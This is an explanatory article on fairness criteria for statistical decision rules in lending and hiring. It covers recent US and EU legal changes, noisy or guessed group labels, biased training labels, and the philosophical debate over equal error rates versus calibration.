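The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements it through Regulation B. The official interpretation appears in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended in July 2026. A statistical scoring system may not use any protected characteristic except age as a variable. More generally, a lender may not treat applicants differently because of race or sex, even without conscious intent to discriminate. A lower threshold for one race therefore appears unlawful even if it is meant to equalize true positive rates.

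Age is an exception, because a lender may favor applicants aged 62 or over and so could lawfully give them a lower threshold. Federal law requires many mortgage lenders to collect information on applicants' race and sex. These lenders can use it to measure the gap in their statistical rates between groups, but cannot close the gap by setting a threshold for each group.

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognized disparate impact through a 1977 provision called the effects test. The CFPB removed the provision in a rule issued on April 22, 2026, and now says the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The bureau had received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21.

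The new rule reduces the legal pressure on lenders to narrow gaps and may make group-blind training riskier. The commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies if a lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. Group-blind training aims to raise a group's statistical rate, often through features associated with that group. The prohibition could cover such a model if read broadly, but a narrower reading limits it to features that the lender picked as stand-ins for race or sex.

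Lenders used to have another option in special purpose credit programs, which serve groups that would otherwise have trouble getting credit. The CFPB's rule bars creditors from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who is eligible for these programs. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the new limits apply to programs that for-profit lenders offer or join.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the rule, as their lawyers' organization announced in Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

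New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument is strong if the only remedy is a separate threshold for each race, but a lender can sometimes change a neutral criterion instead. For instance, a single threshold of 0.3 narrows the gap between groups at the invented lender while holding everyone to the same standard.

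### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European data protection law restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. A developer that wants to check for ethnic bias therefore needs a legal basis for using the data. The AI Act originally provided one in Article 10(5), which *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) discusses. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, added Article 4a to the Act.

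The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lets providers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of data as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers may use this data only if they can't detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. They must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment extends the permission to others that supply or use AI.

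These conditions suit an audit or group-blind training better than group-specific thresholds. A developer can use past applicants' ethnic origins to train a model and then delete the data. Separate thresholds require the ethnic origin of every new applicant for as long as the system runs. The duty to delete the data makes it difficult for a provider to defend the thresholds as a continuing correction of bias. Article 4a also covers only the use of data. European equality law determines whether different thresholds are themselves discriminatory.

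The breadth of the permission was disputed while the amendment was under discussion. In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that the permission remain clearly limited in scope and apply only where strictly necessary. The amendment also postponed the main obligations for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

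### Missing, guessed and noised group labels

Group-blind training still requires group labels for past applicants, and a lender that cannot ask about race may not have them. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) studies training with answers that people have randomized to protect their privacy. With two groups, for example, each person might report their true group with probability 75% and the other with probability 25%. The lender cannot be sure of anyone's group but can still estimate each group's totals.

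If the invented lender's applicants did this, about 1,750 would report A and 1,250 would report B. With a single threshold of 0.5, the approval rates would be 45.7% for those who reported A and 32% for those who reported B. The gap would appear to be 13.7 points instead of 30, because each reported group would include members of both real groups.

The lender can correct for this because it knows how often people give the wrong answer. Of the people it accepts, 800 report A and 400 report B. If *a* and *b* are the numbers it accepts from the real groups, then

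800 = 0.75*a* + 0.25*b*
400 = 0.25*a* + 0.75*b*.

The solution is *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 200. The same calculation gives the real group sizes, 2,000 and 1,000, so the real rates are 50% and 20%.

Mozannar and colleagues prove that if a group-blind rule has exactly equal rates across the reported groups, it also has exactly equal rates across the real ones. This holds for statistical parity and equalized odds, among other conditions. If the rates are only approximately equal, the gap between the real groups can be larger than the gap between the reported ones.

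Setting thresholds by reported group can leave a large gap between the real groups. Suppose the lender uses the most accurate thresholds that equalize the acceptance rates of the reported groups. It accepts everyone who scores 0.8. Among people who report B, it also accepts everyone who scores 0.4 and about 96 of the 400 who score 0.2. Both reported groups then have an acceptance rate of 45.7%, but the real rates are 53% in A and 31% in B, a gap of 22 points.

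To avoid this, Mozannar and colleagues adapt the two-step method of Woodworth and colleagues. The first step trains a group-blind model, and the second adjusts that model's decisions using each person's reported group, while accounting for the noise. In a test on the Adult data, the full method produced smaller gaps than the first step alone at every level of privacy, but lower accuracy. The accuracy loss shrank as the noise decreased.

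Some people may also choose not to give their group. If they decide at random, the lender can still use everyone's data to learn who repays, but has less data for measuring the gap between groups. If the decision depends on repayment, it affects the two conditions differently. Suppose everyone in B who would repay gives their group, but only half of those who would default do. The measured true positive rate is still 64%, because all the repayers are included. The measured acceptance rate is 28.8% instead of 20%, because the lender rejected most of the people who are missing.

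Another option is to guess the group. A common method in the United States estimates race from a person's surname and address. Wrong guesses can make the measured gap larger or smaller than the true one. Suppose the hypothetical lender knew only the scores and assigned each applicant to the more likely group. It would put everyone who scored 0.8 or 0.2 in A and everyone else in B, and would then measure approval rates of 50% and zero, a much larger gap than the true one.

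Using probabilities works better. One in six people who score 0.8 belongs to B, so the lender can count each person with that score as one-sixth of a member of B, and do the same for the other scores. This gives the correct rates of 50% and 20%. For equalized odds, Mozannar and colleagues show that the probability should also depend on whether the person repaid, because probabilities based on features alone can give the wrong answer however much data the lender has. To estimate these probabilities, the lender needs some people whose group and outcome are both known.

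## What the accuracy cost means when labels are biased or groups differ

Researchers measure the loss of accuracy by comparing each decision with a recorded outcome, and the records can be wrong. A manager may underrate good workers from one group, or police may arrest people from one group more often for an offense that both groups commit equally often. A fairness condition can then appear to lower accuracy when it actually raises it. If the records are right, the loss is real, and some philosophers and statisticians argue that equal error rates do not justify it.

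### How wrong labels hide a gain

Suppose an employer has 2,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, half the applicants have an 80% chance of doing the job well and the other half have a 20% chance. The most accurate rule hires the stronger half of each group and is right 80% of the time.

The employer trains its model on managers' ratings of past workers, who had the same mix of abilities. The managers rated A's workers correctly but rated half of B's good workers as poor. The model therefore halves every score in B, from 0.8 to 0.4 and from 0.2 to 0.1. Both scores are below 0.5, so the rule that best matches the ratings rejects everyone in B.

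The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the ratings instead hires the stronger half of each group, which includes 80% of the workers rated good in each of A and B.

| Rule | Correct according to the ratings | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 2,350 (78.3%) | 2,100 (70%) |
| Equal opportunity | 2,250 (75%) | 2,400 (80%) |

An auditor with only the ratings would report that equal opportunity lowers accuracy by 3.3 points. In fact it raises accuracy by 10 points.

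### When equal opportunity recovers the best rule

The employer example is one case of a model from *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019). Group B makes up a share *r* of the population. The best rule accepts the same share of each group and has the same probability *e* of being wrong about any person. The data on A are accurate, but the data on B can be biased in two ways. First, they may include only a share *k*₁ of the people with positive outcomes and a share *k*₀ of those with negative outcomes. Second, they may wrongly show a negative outcome for a random share *v* of the remaining positives.

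Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity, applied to the biased data, recovers the best rule if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) + *r*[(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*v*)*k*₁ − *e* *k*₀] > 0

and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) + *r*[(1 − *e*)*k*₀ − *e*(1 − 2*v*)*k*₁] > 0.

For the employer, *r* is 1/3, *e* is 0.2, *v* is 0.5 and nobody is missing, so the two expressions equal 0.33 and 0.67. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

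Equal opportunity works here for two reasons. First, the managers misrated good workers at random, so they misrated the same fraction of them in B's stronger and weaker halves. The best rule therefore still finds 80% of the workers rated good in B and satisfies the condition. Second, the condition makes B's treatment depend on A's, where the ratings are accurate. Rejecting all of B would require rejecting all of A, which would gain 100 correct decisions in B according to the ratings but lose 600 in A.

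The second reason requires A to be large enough. If B is at most a quarter of the population and *e* is below 1/3, the conditions hold however severe the bias is. But suppose B made up half of the applicants and the managers misrated 80% of its good workers. Rejecting every applicant would then match the ratings better than the best rule does, and equal opportunity would lead the employer to hire no one.

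Sharma and Deshpande explain the recovery by the fact that the bias changes the scores in B but keeps people in the same order, so a lower threshold for B can undo it. For the employer, a score of 0.25 in B corresponds to a true chance of 0.5 of doing the job well. Thresholds of 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B therefore hold both groups to the same true chance, even though they look like a double standard.

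### Biases that equal opportunity cannot repair

Blum and Stangl compare equal opportunity with two alternatives. One of them, reweighting, counts each recorded positive in B more heavily, so positives carry the same weight in B as in A. The table shows which methods can recover the best rule, provided the bias and error rate stay within certain limits.

| Method | Positives missing from B | Positives mislabeled in B | Both problems |
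|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails when positives are mislabeled, because the best rule then appears to violate it. Of every 1,000 workers in B, the managers rated 750 as poor, and 300 of those 750 are in the stronger half, which the best rule selects. The rule's false positive rate therefore appears to be 40% in B, compared with 20% in A.

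Blum and Stangl consider statistical parity inadequate both when people are missing from the data and when they are mislabeled. If half of B's good workers are missing and the model identifies good workers perfectly, the best rule accepts a third of the people recorded in B but half of those in A, which violates statistical parity. Mislabeling alone is less of a problem than Blum and Stangl suggest, because it doesn't change how many people a rule accepts. For the employer, statistical parity leads to the same rule as equal opportunity. Sharma and Deshpande give conditions under which statistical parity also recovers the best rule.

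Equal opportunity has limits too. It works in this model because everyone with a recorded positive outcome really has one. More generally, if a share *m* of a group's recorded positives are correct and the errors are random,

measured true positive rate = *m* × true positive rate + (1 − *m*) × false positive rate.

Suppose the managers had rated B correctly but had favored A by rating half of its poor workers as good. Only two-thirds of A's good ratings would be correct, and the best rule's true positive rate in A would appear to be 60% instead of 80%. The most accurate rule that satisfied equal opportunity on these ratings would hire the stronger half of each group and 500 applicants from the weaker half of A. It would make 2,100 correct decisions, compared with 1,800 for the most accurate rule on these ratings without that condition and 2,400 for the best rule.

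Errors that depend on a person's score cause a similar problem. If the managers misrated 50% of the good workers in the stronger half of B and none in the weaker half, the best rule would appear to select only 67% of B's good workers. To satisfy equal opportunity, the employer would then mistakenly turn away about 167 of A's stronger applicants.

The most important limit is the assumption that the groups have equal base rates. The managers' ratings imply base rates of 50% in A and 25% in B, the same as for the lender's two groups. Equal opportunity lowers accuracy for the lender, whose figures are correct, but raises it for the employer, whose figures come from biased ratings. It is impossible to tell from the recorded base rates alone which situation applies.

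### Simulations in which the true labels are known

Researchers seldom have both the biased labels and the correct ones, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated the bias. They generated some data from scratch. For the rest, they treated the rearrests recorded in COMPAS as correct and added biased labels. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' statistical rates, and performance by F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate.

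Wick and colleagues found that fairer classifiers sometimes performed worse when scored against the biased labels, but the same classifiers performed better when scored against the correct labels. Their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. These tests assumed that group membership is unrelated to the true outcome, which the researchers call the "we're all equal" assumption.

Wick and colleagues also tested COMPAS data in which the groups really differed. Fairness methods reduced performance at first because they removed this difference, but they improved performance once the researchers had added enough label bias. A fairness condition can therefore improve performance even when the groups differ, if the bias in the labels is larger than the real difference.

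Another experiment kept label bias at 20% and added selection bias by making protected-group members with positive outcomes less likely to appear in the training data. An ordinary classifier became unfair to that group. Two fairness methods that relied on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A third method measured the statistical rates on a large unlabeled sample without selection bias and kept the ratio close to 1.

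The remedy depends on the type of bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and finds that reweighing the data corrects selection bias but not label bias. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, mislabeling affected the disadvantaged group's true positive rate far more than leaving its members out of the training data did.

### Unequal error rates from an impartial predictor

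Even when the labels are accurate, a single threshold can produce unequal true positive rates because of infra-marginality. The philosopher Brian Hedden turned this point into a more general objection in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines giving people coins at random and then assigning the people at random to two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor predicts heads if the labeled chance is above 0.5.

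Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Statistical rate | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

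The predictor ignores the rooms and makes the best possible use of the labels, yet it violates statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, even though the base rates are equal. This happens because more of the coins in room B have labels close to 0.5. To equalize the true positive rates with the fewest errors, the predictor would have to predict heads for three-quarters of the people in room B whose coins are labeled 0.4. Hedden concludes that none of these conditions is necessary for a fair prediction. Calibration is the only statistical condition that the example does not rule out.

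Corbett-Davies and Goel make a practical version of the objection with an example of college admissions. A college that followed several popular definitions of fairness would admit a class both less diverse and less well prepared than it could by designing its policy around those two goals.

### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Anyone who wants both calibrated scores and equal error rates faces the results that Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved. Both have short derivations.

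For scores, let *b* be a group's base rate, and let *s*₁ and *s*₀ be the average scores of its members with positive and negative outcomes. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

*b* = *b* *s*₁ + (1 − *b*) *s*₀.

Rearranging gives

*s*₀ / (1 − *s*₁) = *b* / (1 − *b*).

If two groups had the same *s*₁ and *s*₀, the left side would be the same for both, so their base rates would have to be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *s*₁ is 1 and *s*₀ is 0 and the division is undefined. The lender's scores average 0.68 for repayers in A and 0.61 for repayers in B. For defaulters, they average 0.32 in A and 0.13 in B.

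For yes-or-no decisions, let *t* be the true positive rate and *w* the precision. True positives make up *bt* of the group. Since they are a share *w* of all positive decisions, false positives make up *bt*(1 − *w*)/*w* of the group. Dividing by the share of people whose true outcome is negative gives

false positive rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *w*) / *w*] × *t*.

If two groups have the same *w* and *t* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives.

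The COMPAS figures show how much base rates can affect false positive rates. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reports that 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested had a high-risk label, or 44.9%, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23.5%. The rearrest rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that in both groups 63% of those labeled high-risk had been rearrested, and 72% of those rearrested had been labeled high-risk, which are roughly the actual figures for black defendants. By the formula, the false positive rates would still have been 44% for black defendants and 27% for white defendants.

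A lender can still combine calibrated scores with equal opportunity by using group-specific thresholds, but accepted applicants then repay at different rates in different groups. Under the lender's equal-opportunity thresholds, 80% of accepted applicants repay in group A and 67% in group B.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, extend the results to models that satisfy neither condition exactly. They consider models that are calibrated for the population as a whole. For yes-or-no outcomes, a weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the imbalance in errors between groups equals

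mean squared error × difference in a group's share of positive and negative outcomes.

They call this total the unfairness budget. Halving a model's mean squared error halves the budget. In their experiments, many fairness methods mostly replaced one kind of violation with another, and methods that lowered accuracy tended to increase the total. This supports the advice to improve the model before adjusting its decisions, but doesn't establish which violation is worse.

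Some philosophers would relax calibration instead. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition, called Spanning, that keeps some of calibration's useful properties and is compatible with equalized odds. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions whether calibration is necessary for fairness, because people do not regard a lack of it in ordinary hiring as unfair bias.

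### Long's argument against equal error rates

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, and that the same reasoning applies to false negative rates. Equal opportunity requires equal false negative rates, so the argument is also an objection to equal opportunity.

Long's main example is a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher's B grades are correct 80% of the time in both sections.

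| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers wrongly given a B | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers wrongly given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserves an A but gets a B. He complains that being in his section made this mistake four times as likely. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Long argues that if nobody has a reason to prefer belonging to the other group, nobody has a complaint about the unequal rates, and the rates are not unfair.

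This reply works only if moving Filbert's paper to the other section would change nothing. If the teacher were equally likely to misjudge any paper that deserved an A, the error rates would be the same in both sections, so the difference between 10% and 40% needs an explanation. Perhaps the best papers in section 2 were closer to the borderline, in which case Long is right that changing sections would not help. But perhaps the teacher knew less about section 2's topics and couldn't recognize its best work. Filbert would then have a reasonable complaint, even though the teacher's Bs were equally reliable in both sections.

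Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a principle that supports Filbert's side. In their view, a decision rule is unfair if it gives different statistical prospects of benefit or harm to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. For example, if deserving an A justifies getting one, every student who deserves an A should have the same chance of getting one. For a lender, the disagreement is about what justifies a loan. The principle leads to equal opportunity if the justification is that the applicant will actually repay, and to a single threshold if it is the applicant's chance of repaying given the available evidence.

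Long also considers why equal rates seem fair. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are all known to be suitable for a trip that has room for only 120 people. The organizer should hold a lottery in which everyone has a 20% chance of exclusion. That equalizes the rate at which suitable men and women miss out. But a judge or a lender doesn't know who is suitable, and can equalize the rates only by applying different thresholds to people with the same risk.

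Equalizing false positive rates can also hurt a disadvantaged group. Suppose a program gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. A false positive is then a benefit, and black defendants have the higher false positive rate. To equalize the rates, the program would have to raise the threshold for black defendants, refusing money to some of them while giving it to white defendants with the same risk. This is a good argument against equalizing false positive rates in every setting, but a weaker one against equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues define it, which protects people who qualify for a benefit.

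Long accepts different thresholds for another reason. If detention does more harm to black defendants and their communities, a court may need stronger grounds to detain them. Whether it does depends on how much harm an error causes, not on base rates. A high false positive rate can also matter indirectly, for example if detaining many harmless people from one neighborhood damages it more than the same number of detentions would if spread across a city.

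### Replies to the coin example

Hedden acknowledges that room membership is unlike race or gender. It has no history of oppression and doesn't influence how the coins land. Groups of people with equal base rates would probably also have more similar risk distributions than the two rooms do. But one fair predictor that violates a condition is enough to show that the condition is not necessary for fairness.

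*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi that morally different kinds of predictions need different fairness constraints. One relevant difference is that a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about its chance of landing heads, while a lender's score depends on what the lender happened to record. A reliable borrower with few bank records may score 0.4, and if such borrowers are more common in one group, unequal true positive rates reveal a problem that Hedden's coins could not have.

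Hedden's conclusion concerns only predictions, and Hedden allows that fair predictions can lead to unjust decisions when society is already unjust. One possible remedy is to keep the same predictions but use different risk thresholds for different groups when making decisions. The coin example therefore counts against treating every gap in error rates as proof of a biased algorithm, but not against group-specific thresholds as a policy.

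### The same chance but a different decision

Group-specific thresholds can still give different decisions to two people with the same score, which is one argument for group-blind rules. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) review attempts to reconcile equal group rates with similar treatment of similar people. They report that the two goals are often mathematically incompatible, because closing a gap between groups usually requires decisions that depend on the group.

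This objection stands if the scores are accurate and calibrated, so that equal scores mean equal chances. In the employer's case they do not, since an applicant who scores 0.4 in B is as good as one who scores 0.8 in A. Benítez-Peña and colleagues warn that treating similar people similarly can preserve existing inequality if the features used to judge similarity reflect past bias.

### Two causes with the same statistics

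Whether a gap is unfair often depends on what caused it. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues showed that we cannot always identify the cause from scores, outcomes and group membership, by constructing two scenarios with different causes but identical statistics.

In the first scenario, a person's group is related to the outcome, and a second feature, such as a driving record, depends only on the outcome. A score based on the driving record alone satisfies equalized odds. An insurer could predict better by adding the group, or a stand-in such as the languages spoken at home, but it would then give people worse scores because of their group.

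In the second scenario, group membership affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repaying a loan. The most accurate score is income itself. This score violates equalized odds, and correcting the violation means adding points for one group and subtracting them for the other.

In the numerical version, the group *g* is +1 or −1, with half of the people in each. Let *d* stand for the driving record and *m* for income. The best scores are *g* + *d* in the first scenario and *m* in the second. The scores that satisfy equalized odds are *d* and *m* − *g*. In both scenarios, someone whose best score is *R* has a positive outcome with probability

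1 / (1 + e^(−2*R*)).

Two people, one from each group, both have a best score of 0 and a 50% chance of a positive outcome. In the first scenario, they are drivers. The one from group −1 has a driving record of +1 and the one from group +1 has a record of −1, so the best score cancels out a real difference in their records. In the second, they are borrowers with the same income, and the best score treats them alike. In both scenarios, their equalized-odds scores are +1 and −1. Giving them different scores looks reasonable for the drivers but much less so for the borrowers.

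Hardt and colleagues prove that the outcomes, groups, best scores and corrected scores have the same joint distribution in the two scenarios, so any test that uses only these quantities gives the same result for both. Adding the features does not distinguish the scenarios either, because the same data could contain the group, driving record and income, with income equal to the sum of the other two. Telling the scenarios apart requires knowing what the features mean or making an assumption about what causes what. This limit applies equally to calibration, statistical parity and equal opportunity.

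### Causal accounts and data without a trade-off

Causal methods are meant to supply the missing information. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off between fairness and accuracy to features that correlate with group membership and also help predict the outcome. It divides the causal paths from group to outcome into admissible and inadmissible ones. For example, a lender that considers the path through income admissible but the path through the languages spoken at home inadmissible can block only the second. The lender then loses less accuracy, because it keeps information that statistical parity might force it to discard.

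*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses three causal methods to estimate the effect of race in COMPAS, instead of only comparing error rates, and finds bias. This avoids the objection that error rates differ whenever base rates do. But as Hardt and colleagues showed, the same data can fit more than one causal explanation, so the finding is only as reliable as its assumptions. Deciding which causal routes are admissible is a moral judgment, and people who disagree about it will also disagree about how much accuracy must be given up for fairness.

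A different line of work asks what data would have to look like for the trade-off to disappear. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues call a distribution ideal if the best unconstrained rule is exactly fair whatever the costs of the two kinds of error. For a single feature that follows a normal distribution among the qualified and the unqualified members of each group, they prove that the data are ideal for equal opportunity exactly when three things match across groups:

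- the gap between the average qualified and unqualified member, measured in standard deviations of the qualified
- the ratio of the two standard deviations
- the base rate.

For example, suppose qualified applicants average 70 on a test in group A and 60 in group B, and unqualified applicants average 50 and 40. The standard deviation is 10 for all four sets of applicants, and half of each group is qualified. The most accurate thresholds are 60 for A and 50 for B, and with them the employer accepts 84% of the qualified applicants in each group. Equal opportunity does not reduce accuracy here, even though A's scores average 10 points higher, as long as the employer may use a different threshold for each group.

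Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also give methods for finding the nearest ideal distribution and shifting the data toward it. In their experiments, this improved fairness without reducing performance, and sometimes performance improved too. Shifting the data is a sound correction if the original data were biased. If they were accurate, the shifted data misrepresent the real applicants, and the employer should check the model's accuracy on the original data.

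Collecting better data can reduce both errors and gaps between groups without any assumption about bias. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites research in which adding data or correcting bias in existing data improved both fairness and accuracy. These gains are consistent with the proofs that a fairness condition cannot raise accuracy, because the proofs hold the information and labels fixed, while these projects changed one or the other.
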